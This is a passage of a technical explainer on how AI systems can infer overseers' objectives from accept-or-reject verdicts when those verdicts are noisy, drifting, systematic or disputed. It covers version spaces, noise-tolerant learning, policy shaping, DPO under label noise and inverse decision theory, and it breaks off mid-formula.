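# Inferring what overseers want from accept or reject verdicts when the verdicts are inconsistent

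## The problem, and how it is solved when overseers never err

Many AI systems learn what people want by producing an answer or suggesting an action, which a person then accepts or rejects. The system has to infer what that person wants from a series of these verdicts. Customers give such feedback when they press a thumbs-up button, as do safety teams when they pass or block a new version of a model. These verdicts are easy to collect, but a rejection comes without a reason. People are also inconsistent, and the same reviewer may accept a reply on Monday and reject a nearly identical one on Thursday.

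An *overseer* is a person, group or system whose judgements should guide the AI system. A *proposal* is an action or answer that the AI system puts to an overseer, and a *verdict* is the overseer's decision to accept or reject it. The AI system starts with a finite list of *candidate objectives*, which are rules the overseers might hold about what counts as good. The *intended objective* is the candidate they actually hold, if any. Mathematically, each candidate is a reward function that equals 1 for proposals that satisfy the rule and 0 for the rest.

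Suppose an assistant drafts replies to a company's customers, and a supervisor accepts or rejects each draft. The assistant considers three objectives she might hold. Under A, a reply is good if it is accurate; under B, if it pleases the customer; and under C, if it is short.

| Draft reply | Verdict under A | Verdict under B | Verdict under C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, accurate, displeasing | accept | reject | reject |
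| Long, inaccurate, pleasing | reject | accept | reject |
| Short, inaccurate, displeasing | reject | reject | accept |
| Long, accurate, pleasing | accept | accept | reject |
| Short, accurate, pleasing | accept | accept | accept |

The long, accurate, displeasing reply is a *distinguishing proposal* because the candidate objectives imply different verdicts on it, so either verdict rules out at least one of them. If the supervisor accepts it, only A remains, and if she accepts the long, inaccurate, pleasing reply, only B remains. The assistant learns nothing from the short, accurate, pleasing reply, since she will accept it whichever of the three objectives she holds.

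### Ruling candidates out

If the supervisor never errs, the assistant can eliminate every candidate that conflicts with a verdict. *Version Spaces* (Mitchell, 1977) describes this procedure for learning rules from positive and negative examples, and discusses its use in Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy. The version space is the set of remaining candidates. Suppose the supervisor holds B. She rejects the long, accurate, displeasing reply, which removes A. She then accepts the long, inaccurate, pleasing one, which removes C and leaves only B. If she had held A, her verdict on the first reply would have been enough to identify it.

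For a longer list, the number of verdicts needed depends on how evenly each proposal divides the candidates. Suppose the supervisor may require any combination of accuracy, pleasantness and brevity, including none of them, which makes eight candidates. A short, pleasant, inaccurate reply passes under the four that do not require accuracy and fails under the four that do, so her verdict halves the list. A reply that lacks only pleasantness halves the remaining four, and one that lacks only brevity halves the remaining two. Three verdicts therefore identify one of eight candidates, and ten can identify one of 1,024. If every verdict halves the list, identifying one of N candidates takes log₂ N verdicts. No method can guarantee an answer with fewer, because v verdicts have only 2ᵛ possible sequences and each candidate must produce a different one.

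Nowak (2009), in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, analysed the greedy version of this strategy. For each candidate h and proposal x, h(x) is +1 if h implies acceptance of x and −1 if it implies rejection. At each step, the algorithm picks the proposal that minimises |Σ h(x)|, summed over the surviving candidates. It then obtains the verdict and keeps the candidates that agree with it. In the A/B/C example, the sum is −1 for the long, accurate, displeasing reply and +3 for the short, accurate, pleasing one, so the algorithm starts with a reply like the first. The greedy algorithm may not always give the shortest possible sequence of proposals, but finding the shortest is NP-complete, a result Nowak credits to Hyafil and Rivest.

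An even split is not always possible. Suppose there are N candidates and N replies, and each candidate implies that the overseer would accept only one reply, a different reply for each candidate. A rejection then removes only one candidate, so the system may need N − 1 verdicts. With 1,024 candidates, that is 1,023 verdicts, while halving would take ten.

Nowak gave two conditions that together exclude such cases. The first requires the pattern of verdicts to change gradually across proposals. Proposals are grouped so that each candidate implies the same verdict on every proposal in a group, and two groups are neighbours if at most k candidates imply different verdicts on them. A chain of neighbours must link every group to every other. The second condition concerns a number c*, which is near 0 when some mix of proposals would draw acceptances and rejections about equally often under every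 candidate. The search then ends after at most log N / log(1/λ) verdicts, rounded up, where λ is the larger of (1 + c*)/2 and (k + 1)/(k + 2). With k = 1 and c* = 0, this allows at most 18 verdicts for 1,024 candidates. In the case of one reply per candidate, c* is 1 − 2/N, which is so close to 1 for a long list that the bound is useless.

### What elimination takes for granted

The list has to contain the intended objective, in which case the problem is *realizable*. Suppose the supervisor wants replies that are both accurate and pleasing, but the assistant considers only A, B and C. She rejects the long, accurate, displeasing reply, which rules out A, and the long, inaccurate, pleasing one, which rules out B. Only C remains, so the assistant starts writing short replies, although she doesn't care about length. Exposing the mistake would take a further test. For example, if the assistant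 showed her a long, accurate, pleasing reply, she would accept it, which would rule out C and leave the list empty.

An empty list at least shows that something is wrong. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* gives an example in the section *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space*. A program learns which articles a user reads, and considers only rules that join simple features with "and", such as "about crime and not local". After five articles, two rules remain, and only an article about local crime can separate them. If the user then reads an article about music that has nothing to do with crime, no rule of the permitted form is left.

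The system must also be able to show proposals that distinguish the objectives. If company policy allows the assistant to draft only what is both accurate and pleasing, A and B imply the same verdict on every draft, and no number of verdicts will separate them. An objective is *identifiable* if unlimited verdicts of the given kind would single it out. C is identifiable under this policy because the assistant may still vary the length, but A and B are not. Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026), in *PAC Learning with Query Feedback*, built this restriction into their model of learning from one yes-or-no reply per example. The learner may ask only questions from a family fixed in advance, and some possible answers can remain indistinguishable under every question in it.

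Finally, elimination assumes that there is one objective, that it stays fixed while the verdicts come in, and that no verdict is wrong. Teh and Goldberg (2026), in *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, assume exact answers in a model where a developer asks stakeholders whether a proposed deployment is acceptable. They consider this assumption most suitable when an automated test with a fixed pass mark decides, and they treat it as an idealised baseline for human reviewers, who may be unsure about deployments close to the limit of what they would accept.

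One wrong verdict is enough to make the method fail. Suppose the supervisor holds A but misreads the long, accurate, displeasing reply and rejects it. The assistant eliminates A. She then correctly rejects the long, inaccurate, pleasing reply, which eliminates B and leaves only C. The next time she accepts a long, accurate reply, C is eliminated too, and no candidates remain. Even a hundred more such acceptances would not restore A, because the procedure does not record how well eliminated candidates would have done.

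The supervisor who wanted replies both accurate and pleasing produced the same two rejections, so the assistant cannot tell from them whether a supervisor made a mistake or wants something that isn't among its candidates. Showing the long, accurate, displeasing reply again would help, because a supervisor who had misread it would probably accept it this time. A system that allows for mistakes will therefore lower a candidate's probability after a conflicting verdict instead of discarding the candidate, and will need more verdicts when the error rate is higher.

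### Why verdicts conflict

Verdicts are *inconsistent* when no single candidate on the list fits all of them. Inconsistency can arise because the list lacks the intended objective, or from four other sources: random error, systematic error, change over time and disagreement among overseers.

A random error is a wrong verdict that occurs by chance, independently of other verdicts. The supervisor who misreads one draft in twenty will usually read it correctly the next time, so the majority of several verdicts on the same draft is more reliable than any one of them. *Generalized Binary Search For Split-Neighborly Problems* (2018) describes noise as non-persistent when the learner can ask the same question repeatedly, and credits Kääriäinen with a way to reduce that case to the error-free one.

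A systematic error recurs whenever the same kind of proposal comes up, so asking again produces the same wrong verdict. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two common kinds in data on human preferences: longer answers look more helpful than they are, and people prefer fluent wrong answers. Systematic error can be hard to notice because the verdicts may still be consistent. A supervisor who means to enforce accuracy, but takes a pleasing tone as proof of it, may give verdicts that all fit B, so that elimination ends at B without any contradiction. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a similar theorem. If the way an evaluator's errors arise during training is learnable, a robustly capable agent is guaranteed to generalise undesirably.

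Verdicts can conflict without any error if the supervisor's objective changes over time. She may hold A in spring and B in autumn, after a wave of complaints about tone. Each verdict was right on the day she gave it, but pooling them misleads because the older ones reflect an objective she has dropped. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests calibration tasks and periodic audits to address such drift.

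When there are several overseers, their combined verdicts can be contradictory even if each overseer is consistent. If one supervisor holds A and a colleague holds C, long, accurate replies pass or fail depending on who is on duty. Natural-language researchers long treated such disagreement as noise around one true label and settled it by majority vote. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, surveyed more than 110 works and found a shift towards treating it as information about how people's perspectives differ. Overseers can also disagree while believing that they apply the same standard. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may read as informative and another as emotionally supportive. Each can apply their own reading consistently, so checking annotators against their own earlier answers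 will not reveal the difference.

Real raters often contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues examined two datasets used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the practice of training a model on people's judgements of its outputs. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs of scores that the same person gave to nearly identical exchanges were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One annotator scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were, and their ratings differed by more than 15 points in about 29% of 281 comparisons between prompts with the same meaning but different wording. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a reworded version.

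These are graded scores, and Xu and Jurgens note that finer scales amplify variability compared with two-way labels, so the percentages do not carry over directly to accept or reject verdicts. Two-way verdicts can still be inconsistent, however. For example, any cut-off above 10 and up to 100 would have split the three scores for the greeting into acceptances and rejections. Xu and Jurgens also cite a study by Abercrombie and colleagues in which annotators answered inconsistently about a quarter of the time across four language tasks.

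The contradictions in PluriHarms did not look purely random either. Annotators with above-median inconsistency rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than the others, and when Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority judgement on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Part of the 13-point gap could come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to contradict herself. Still, a method that assumes independent random errors would average this pattern into its estimate.

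The system can tell the four sources apart only if it has a record of who gave each verdict and when, and if some proposals are judged more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues chose their two datasets because annotators had rated similar items repeatedly. In more widely used datasets, the same person rarely rates the same output twice.

### Naming the objective and acting acceptably

A system may aim to identify the intended objective, or only to act in a way the overseers accept. The second goal can be much easier. In the A/B/C example, the short, accurate, pleasing reply is acceptable under every candidate objective, so an assistant that can always write one never has to find out which objective its supervisor holds. The two goals also conflict, because a proposal that is safe under all candidates yields no information about which is correct, while any proposal that would distinguish between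 them risks rejection. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) studies the easier goal, in a realizable problem where several responses to a prompt may be correct and the learner need only find one.

Acting acceptably is possible only if an acceptable proposal exists. Teh and Goldberg give an example in which a developer can split traffic between two versions of a chatbot. The cautious version gives harmful replies to 0.1% of risky prompts and refuses 15% of harmless requests, while the permissive version gives harmful replies to 0.9% and refuses 3%. A safety team accepts at most 0.5% harmful replies, and a customer accepts at most 10% refusals. Sending 55% of conversations to the cautious version satisfies both, with rates of 0.46% and 9.6%, and the developer could find this split from accept or reject verdicts without learning either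 limit exactly. Then a regulator caps harmful replies at 0.3%. At least 75% of the traffic must now go to the cautious version, but the customer's limit allows at most about 58%. Since no split satisfies both the regulator and the customer, the developer has to know how badly each split fails.

Even unlimited, error-free verdicts do not always contain that information. In Teh and Goldberg's model, each stakeholder scores the versions and accepts a split if its average score reaches a threshold. The severity of a violation is the distance from the rejected split to the boundary of what the stakeholder accepts. Her verdicts determine that boundary if she scores at least one version above her threshold or rejects exactly one version, but not otherwise. Suppose there are three versions, and she accepts only the first, whose score exactly equals her threshold. She then rejects every split that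 gives any traffic to the other two. Her verdicts would be the same whether the second version were ten times worse than the third or ten times better, so the developer knows exactly which splits she accepts but cannot tell which of the others she would mind least.

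## One overseer who errs at random

An assistant that expects mistakes can give each candidate objective a probability and revise these probabilities after every verdict, instead of eliminating candidates. The revised probabilities are the *posterior*. To calculate them, the assistant needs an assumption about how mistakes arise. The simplest is that the overseer gives the wrong verdict with a fixed probability η, independently each time.

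Consider a draft that A (accuracy) would accept and B (pleasing the customer) would reject. If the supervisor holds A, she accepts it with probability 1 − η. If she holds B, she accepts it only by mistake, with probability η. By Bayes' rule, an acceptance multiplies the odds of A over B by the ratio of the two:

odds after = odds before × (1 − η)/η

A rejection divides the odds by the same factor, (1 − η)/η, which is 19 when η is 0.05, 4 when it is 0.2, and 1.5 when it is 0.4. Opposite verdicts cancel, so if Δ more verdicts favour A than favour B, the odds are multiplied by ((1 − η)/η)^Δ.

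This rule lets the assistant recover when its supervisor held A but misread the long, accurate, displeasing reply. With η = 0.2 and equal starting probabilities, the posterior changes as follows.

| Verdict | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects the long, accurate, displeasing reply by mistake | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Rejects the long, inaccurate, pleasing reply | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| Accepts the first reply on a second showing | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
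| Accepts it again | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Accepts it once more | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

A candidate that conflicts with k of n verdicts receives a weight of η^k (1 − η)^(n − k). If all candidates start out equally probable and η is below 1/2, the candidate with the fewest conflicts is the most probable.

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping* (2013), applied the same rule to software agents that learn to play games while a trainer labels their moves "right" or "wrong". They write C for the trainer's consistency, which is 1 − η. If an action in a given situation has received Δ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the probability that it is optimal is

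C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8, the probability that an action is optimal is 0.8 after one approval, 0.94 after two, and 0.2 after a single disapproval. If each situation has only one optimal action, approval of one action also counts against the others, and the probability becomes proportional to C^Δ (1 − C)^S, where S is the sum of the other actions' Δ. The agent multiplies this probability by its own estimate that the action is best, which it bases on the points it scores in the game.

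Earlier methods converted "right" and "wrong" into bonus points and penalties, whose size the designer had to choose. Griffith and colleagues compared their method, policy shaping, with three of these in small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, using a simulated trainer. They scored each method on a scale where 0 is learning without a trainer and 1 is the maximum possible reward. With a flawless trainer who labelled every move, policy shaping scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, against 0.58 and 0.16 for the best of the others. When the trainer labelled half the moves and was right 80% of the time, policy shaping led in Frogger by 0.22 to 0.09 but trailed in Pac-Man by 0.13 to 0.25. In a larger Frogger game, the other methods had almost no effect until retuned, while policy shaping still helped because its one parameter, C, does not depend on the size of the game.

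Policy shaping infers which moves the trainer approves of, not the objective behind them. It treats each pair of situation and action as a separate problem, so a label on one move gives no information about a similar move elsewhere. Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz addressed this in *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces* by training a neural network to generalise from the labels. A list of candidate objectives also makes it possible to generalise, since each candidate implies a verdict on every proposal.

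### What noise costs

Suppose the assistant shows n drafts that separate A from B and then adopts the objective that most of the verdicts support. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent trials is likely to stray from its expected value, puts the probability of a wrong majority at no more than exp(−2n(1/2 − η)²). For 99% confidence, n must therefore be at least

ln 100 / (2(1/2 − η)²)

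This comes to 26 verdicts when η is 0.2 and 231 when it is 0.4. The inequality overestimates the number needed: adding up the exact probabilities shows that 13 verdicts are enough at η = 0.2. The assistant can do better still by stopping as soon as its posterior passes 99%, which at η = 0.2 happens when one objective is four verdicts ahead.

| Error rate η | Factor per verdict | Majority vote (Hoeffding) | Average number with early stopping |
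|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19 | 12 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 26 | 7 |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 231 | 59 |
| 0.45 | 1.2 | 922 | 226 |

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, extended this analysis to a list of any finite length. Their learner receives random proposals rather than choosing them. Each verdict is wrong with probability η, and the learner picks the candidate that conflicts with the fewest verdicts. Kearns (1998), in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries*, credits them with formalising the simplest type of label noise, which became a common model in experimental work.

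To see why this works, let d be the probability that a candidate and the intended objective imply different verdicts on a random proposal. The candidate conflicts with the overseer's verdict either when they differ and she judges correctly, or when they agree and she errs. Its expected rate of conflict is therefore

d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η)

For the intended objective, d is 0 and the rate is η. A candidate that is wrong about more than a fraction ε of proposals has a rate at least ε(1 − 2η) higher. Noise therefore multiplies the gap the learner must detect by 1 − 2η. The number of samples needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of its size, so noise multiplies that number by 1/(1 − 2η)², which is about 2.8 at η = 0.2, 25 at η = 0.4 and 100 at η = 0.45.

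Applying Hoeffding's inequality to all N candidates at once shows that

2 ln(N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)

verdicts are enough to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a candidate that is wrong about at most a fraction ε of proposals. For 1,024 candidates, 99% confidence, ε = 0.1 and η = 0.2, this is about 6,400 verdicts. A list of a million candidates needs only about 10,300. The number grows with the logarithm of N because each extra candidate is one more that might fit well by luck, and the probability of such luck falls exponentially as verdicts accumulate. Angluin and Laird note that Laird later improved the dependence on accuracy from 1/ε² to 1/ε.

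A system that can choose its proposals needs far fewer verdicts. If every question can halve the list, ten questions separate 1,024 candidates. By Hoeffding's inequality, asking each question 39 times and taking the majority keeps the risk that any majority is wrong below 1% at η = 0.2. The system then identifies the intended objective exactly, using 390 verdicts. The saving depends on getting an independent answer each time the system repeats a question.

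When η is exactly 1/2, verdicts carry no information about the overseer's objective, however many there are. She is as likely to accept a draft as to reject it whatever her objective, so each verdict leaves the odds unchanged and every candidate has the same expected rate of conflict. Above 1/2, verdicts become informative again if the system knows that they are more often wrong than right. It can then reverse them, so an overseer who is wrong 80% of the time is as useful as one who is wrong 20% of the time.

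Counting conflicts for every candidate also takes computing time, since there are over a million candidates if the supervisor may require any combination of 20 qualities. Angluin and Laird proved that deciding whether some combination conflicts with at most a given number of verdicts is NP-complete. They avoided the search by testing each possible requirement separately. If the supervisor requires accuracy, she accepts inaccurate drafts only by mistake, so she accepts a proportion η of them. If she doesn't require it, she accepts more of them, as long as some meet her other requirements. With 20 qualities, this takes 20 tests instead of over a million conflict counts. The method finds a good approximation in polynomial time for a broad family of logical rules.

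### When the error rate is unknown

Assuming a wrong value below 1/2 for the error rate η changes how soon the system is confident enough to stop collecting verdicts, but not which of two initially equally likely objectives it favours. A system that assumes η = 0.05 passes 99% confidence as soon as one objective is two verdicts ahead. If the true rate is 0.4, that objective is wrong 31% of the time.

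Angluin and Laird showed how to estimate the overseer's error rate, η, from the verdicts. On average, the intended objective conflicts with a fraction η of the verdicts and every other candidate conflicts with at least as many, so the lowest conflict rate among the candidates is an estimate of η. Their procedure starts with the assumption that η is below 1/4. If the lowest observed rate is not well below this bound, the procedure raises the bound to 3/8, then 7/16, halving its distance to 1/2 and collecting a larger sample each time. Estimating η this way adds little to the total number of verdicts needed.

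The estimate is only sound if the list contains the intended objective. Suppose again that the supervisor wants replies that are both accurate and pleasing, and never errs, but the assistant considers only A, B and C. If half the drafts have each quality, independently of the other, A and B each conflict with 25% of her verdicts and C with 50%. The assistant concludes that she errs a quarter of the time. It then treats each rejected draft that is accurate but displeasing as evidence for B, and each one that is pleasing but inaccurate as evidence for A. The two kinds are equally common on average, but their counts rarely match exactly. After 100 drafts, a lead of seven for one kind or the other is typical, which at η = 0.25 gives odds of about 2,000 to 1 between A and B. Chance therefore leaves the assistant almost certain that her objective is A, or that it is B, when it is neither.

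The problem could be detected because the supposed mistakes would all fall on drafts with exactly one of the two qualities, whereas random errors would also affect drafts with both or neither.

Tests of policy shaping give some idea of how a wrong estimate of the trainer's consistency, C, affects learning. When Griffith and colleagues set C to 0.55 for a trainer whose true consistency was 0.8, the agent learned about as slowly as it did without a trainer. Setting C to 1 sped up learning in both games, but they warn that an overestimate can make the agent settle on a worse strategy, especially when labels are scarce. In *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021) found that fixing C at 0.8 severely harmed performance when the simulated trainer's true consistency was different.

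Yamagata and colleagues address this by estimating C while the agent learns, and their method also extends to several trainers. The algorithm alternates between estimating which actions are optimal, given the current value of C, and re-estimating C as the proportion of labels that match those estimates. Game scores also provide evidence about which actions are optimal, so the method can recognise a trainer who is usually wrong. In their Pac-Man simulations, a trainer who was right 20% of the time was about as helpful as one who was right 80% of the time. Labels alone might not have been enough, because if the list contains both a rule and its opposite, an overseer who holds the rule and errs 20% of the time produces the same verdicts as one who holds the opposite and errs 80% of the time.

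### Errors that repeat

Independence is a strong assumption when the system asks the same question more than once. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) assume it in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, but acknowledge that a teacher who has misjudged a move once may be more likely to misjudge it again. In the extreme case, a supervisor has a 20% chance of misjudging a draft and repeats the first verdict every time. Ten identical verdicts then carry no more information than one. The correct odds that the verdict is right are 4 to 1, but an assistant that assumes independence calculates 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one. Asking 26 times leaves the chance of error at 20%, instead of reducing it to 1% as in the Hoeffding calculation.

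Using a different draft for each question solves the problem if the supervisor's misreadings of different drafts are unrelated. This is a reason to prefer Angluin and Laird's fresh random proposals to repeated questions, although fresh proposals need more verdicts. Using different drafts does not help against systematic errors.

Cederborg and colleagues compared human teachers with a simulated teacher that made systematic errors. They asked 26 volunteers to judge the moves in recorded Pac-Man games, and the simulated teacher judged the same moves by comparing them with a single winning strategy. It was perfectly consistent, but that meant it would always disapprove of good moves that belonged to other winning strategies. An agent that learned with the volunteers' judgements averaged 462 points per game on one board and 413 on another. With the simulated teacher it averaged 444 and 372, and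 without any teacher it averaged 426 and 354. The agent assumed C = 0.7 for both kinds of teacher. The volunteers probably did better because they approved of several ways to win, so their occasional mistakes did less damage than the simulated teacher's narrow standard.

### Errors that become rarer as the stakes rise

A fixed error rate is also unrealistic because people seldom accept a dreadful reply but often hesitate over a borderline one. The *Boltzmann model* allows for this. It assumes that a person picks an option with probability proportional to exp(r/ω), where r is the option's reward and ω is the amount of noise. Between two options whose rewards differ by g, the probability of picking the better one is

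σ(g/ω) = 1 / (1 + exp(−g/ω))

Im and Li (2025) use this form in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* for people who choose between two answers. It also suits accept or reject verdicts if g is the distance between a draft's quality and the supervisor's pass mark, but the candidate objectives must then give graded scores rather than only 1 or 0. With ω = 1, the error rate is 50% for a draft exactly at the pass mark, 27% at a distance of 1, and 5% at a distance of 3.

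Under this model, the overseer is more often right than wrong about every draft that is not exactly at the pass mark. The intended objective therefore still has the lowest expected rate of conflict with the verdicts, and a system that wrongly assumes a fixed error rate will still find it eventually. Until then, the system's confidence will be inaccurate, because it gives too much weight to verdicts on borderline drafts and too little to verdicts on clear ones. It may also choose its questions badly. A draft that splits the list evenly is a poor question if the overseer finds it hard to judge, and the system could learn more from a less even split with a clear answer.

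Boltzmann errors can show how much an overseer minds a violation, which perfect verdicts may not. Teh and Goldberg's stakeholders, who never err, reject slight and severe violations alike, whereas a Boltzmann overseer would accept the slight violation more often. However, the frequency of her mistakes would indicate how much she minds only relative to ω, since doubling ω and every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

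The model fails when important mistakes are hard to see. Suppose a pleasing reply contains a subtle but serious legal mistake, and scores 3 below the pass mark under A and 3 above it under B. The assistant expects a supervisor who holds A to accept this reply only 5% of the time, so it treats an acceptance as evidence favoring B by about 20 to 1. If she would actually miss such a mistake 40% of the time, the ratio should be at most 2.5 to 1. A few such oversights would lead the assistant to conclude that she cares about pleasing customers and not about accuracy.

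### What trainers mean by silence

Real overseers often give no verdict. The volunteers in Cederborg and colleagues' experiment were silent 30% of the time. An assistant that ignores silence may lose information, because some people comment only on good work and others only on bad work.

*Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) added silence to the error model and tested the result with people. In this model, the trainer misjudges an action with probability ε, the equivalent of η here. She then stays silent with probability μ⁺ if she thinks the action correct and μ⁻ if she thinks it incorrect. Otherwise she rewards an action she thinks correct and punishes one she thinks incorrect. A trainer with μ⁺ = 0.1 and μ⁻ = 0.9 mostly gives rewards. If her error rate is 0.05, she is silent after 14% of correct actions and 86% of incorrect ones,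 so her silence multiplies the odds that the action was wrong by about 6. If μ⁺ = μ⁻, silence gives no information about whether the action was correct.

Participants in their two volunteer studies trained a cartoon dog to chase away rats. Every two seconds a rat appeared at one of 12 points around the screen, and the dog ran towards one of the four edges. The participant could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. There are 4¹², or almost 17 million, ways to assign an edge to each point, but the algorithm could treat each point as a separate choice among four edges.

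In the first study, 71 of the 126 participants completed at least one training session. The researchers compared SABL, an algorithm that updates a posterior and here assumed μ⁺ = μ⁻, with two algorithms that count rewards as +1 and punishments as −1 and average them. SABL learned the whole behaviour in 53% of sessions, while the averaging algorithms did so in 17% and 19%. The second study, which 26 of 43 participants completed, compared SABL with I-SABL, a version that infers μ⁺ and μ⁻ during training. I-SABL learned the whole behaviour in 50% of sessions, while SABL did so in 23%.

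I-SABL probably gained so much because of who took part. Loftin and colleagues had recruited some participants from dog-training communities, where it is common to reward and not punish. Trainers in 125 of the 227 volunteer sessions mostly rewarded correct actions and ignored incorrect ones, and those in 93 usually responded to both. When paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk trained the same dog, only 14% of sessions followed the first pattern, so inferring the meaning of silence would have helped fewer of these workers.

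About 8.5% of the volunteers' explicit responses were wrong, compared with 3.4% in one of the Mechanical Turk studies. These errors were not all independent. One participant reported pressing the wrong buttons at first, and another had trouble with timing early on, so mistakes may have clustered at the start of a session.

Loftin and colleagues also ran simulations that are closer to the problem of choosing among candidate objectives. The agent moved around a grid, and the simulated trainer's objective was one of 192, each a combination of a destination and obstacles to avoid. With a trainer who mainly gave rewards, I-SABL took 69 steps on average to identify the objective. SABL took 153 when it ignored silence. When it treated silence as approval, it failed to learn the correct behaviour in most runs, because it counted the trainer's silence after wrong moves as evidence that those moves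 were right.

### Training language models on noisy preferences

Developers of language models often ask people to choose the better of two answers instead of accepting or rejecting one. *Preference optimization* trains a model on these choices. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, makes the model more likely than its starting version to produce the chosen answer and less likely to produce the other.

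Im and Li proved a guarantee for DPO and related methods when some of the choices are wrong. In their simplified setting, the model represents each prompt as a point on a sphere in d dimensions. The prompts form two clusters, and the correct choice between two possible answers depends only on the cluster. A number γ measures how tightly the points gather around each cluster's centre. The developer has N labels, each reversed with probability η, and trains for a limited number of steps. If the centres are far enough apart and

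η ≤ 1/2 − O(((2 + γ)/γ) √(log N / N)),

then, with high probability, the trained model prefers the wrong answer on at most a fraction c · exp(−dγ²/(5(2 + γ))) of new prompts, where c is a constant.

The bound does not contain η, so wrong labels do not weaken the guarantee as long as the error rate stays below the limit, which approaches 1/2 as N grows. The guarantee's strength depends heavily on how tight the clusters are. With 512 dimensions and γ = 1, the exponential is about e⁻³⁴, which is practically zero, but with γ = 1/8 it is about 0.5 and the bound guarantees very little. For loosely clustered data, Im and Li find that the number of labels must grow at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2η)²), ignoring logarithmic terms. The noise factor, 1/(1 − 2η)², also appears in Angluin and Laird's bound. It equals 4 when 25% of labels are wrong, and Im and Li cite estimates that the error rate is higher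 than that in HH-RLHF, a popular dataset of human preferences.

Im and Li tested the theory by training Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, on two sets of statements and reversing between 0% and 50% of the labels. One set was about a desire to remove safety precautions, and the other was about a willingness to make acausal trades, which are bargains between agents that cannot influence each other. The average representations of positive and negative statements were 5.1 apart in the first set and 18.3 in the second. As the theory predicts, accuracy stayed high at higher error rates for the second set, while for the first it soon began to fall almost in a straight line. A version of the model already trained to follow instructions separated the statements more widely and lost less accuracy to label errors, and a smaller model did worse on both measures. The results were similar when they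 made errors more likely for close choices, as in the Boltzmann model.

In all these tests, the researchers added random errors to fairly clean data. The tests therefore confirm the theory for random errors but don't show how well it describes human errors. Im and Li say the guarantee also covers labels with different error rates if η is their average. This is safe only when the rates are unrelated to the content of the prompts, because Angluin and Laird give an example in which the average error rate is below 1/2 but a wrong rule fits the verdicts better than the right one.

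## An overseer who must judge without knowing the outcome

An overseer can judge well and still give a verdict that turns out wrong. Suppose a draft promises a customer a refund, and the overseer must accept or reject it before anyone can check the contract. She can only estimate how likely the draft is to be correct. If she accepts drafts that are 85% likely to be correct, about 15% of them will contain errors. An assistant that treated those wrong verdicts as random error would lose useful information, because the risks she takes show how much she minds accepting a wrong draft compared with rejecting a correct one.

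*Inverse decision theory* is a method for inferring from such choices how bad the decision maker considers one kind of mistake compared with another. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, credit the idea to Davies and to Swartz and colleagues, who applied it to doctors choosing treatments after a few tests. Laidlaw and Russell themselves work out when the inference succeeds and how many decisions it needs. Their paper contains proofs but no experiments.

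In their model, the overseer sees evidence x about a proposal, from which she can work out the probability q(x) that the proposal is good. She then accepts or rejects it. The candidate objectives all count the same proposals as good, but they differ in how heavily they penalize accepting a bad proposal relative to rejecting a good one.

### The threshold

Only the ratio of these two costs affects her verdicts, so Laidlaw and Russell rescale them to add up to 1. A wrong acceptance then costs c and a wrong rejection costs 1 − c. If she accepts a proposal that is good with probability q, her expected cost is (1 − q)c. If she rejects it, her expected cost is q(1 − c). The difference between the two is c − q, so she does best to accept exactly when

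q ≥ c

If a wrong acceptance is four times as bad as a wrong rejection, c is 4/5, and she accepts only drafts that are at least 80% likely to be correct. If the two errors are equally bad, her threshold is 50%. The table shows both cases, with the harm from a wrong rejection set to 1.

| Chance that the draft is correct | Expected cost of rejecting | Expected cost of accepting (4 to 1) | Verdict (4 to 1) | Expected cost of accepting (equal) | Verdict (equal) |
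|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.4 | 2.4 | reject | 0.6 | reject |
| 60% | 0.6 | 1.6 | reject | 0.4 | accept |
| 75% | 0.75 | 1.0 | reject | 0.25 | accept |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.4 | accept | 0.1 | accept |

Only drafts between 50% and 80% are distinguishing proposals, and one verdict on any of them shows which of the two objectives she holds. If c could be any number between 0 and 1, each verdict narrows the range of possible values. If she accepts a draft whose probability is q, c is at most q, and if she rejects it, c is higher than q. If the assistant can choose its drafts, it can halve this range each time, so four verdicts are enough to estimate c to within about 0.03.

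### How many verdicts it takes

Laidlaw and Russell consider a system that cannot choose the proposals and only watches the overseer judge random ones. The system picks any estimate ĉ that fits all her verdicts. Their main theorem says that ĉ is within ε of c, with probability at least 1 − δ, once the number of verdicts m satisfies

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (p_c ε)

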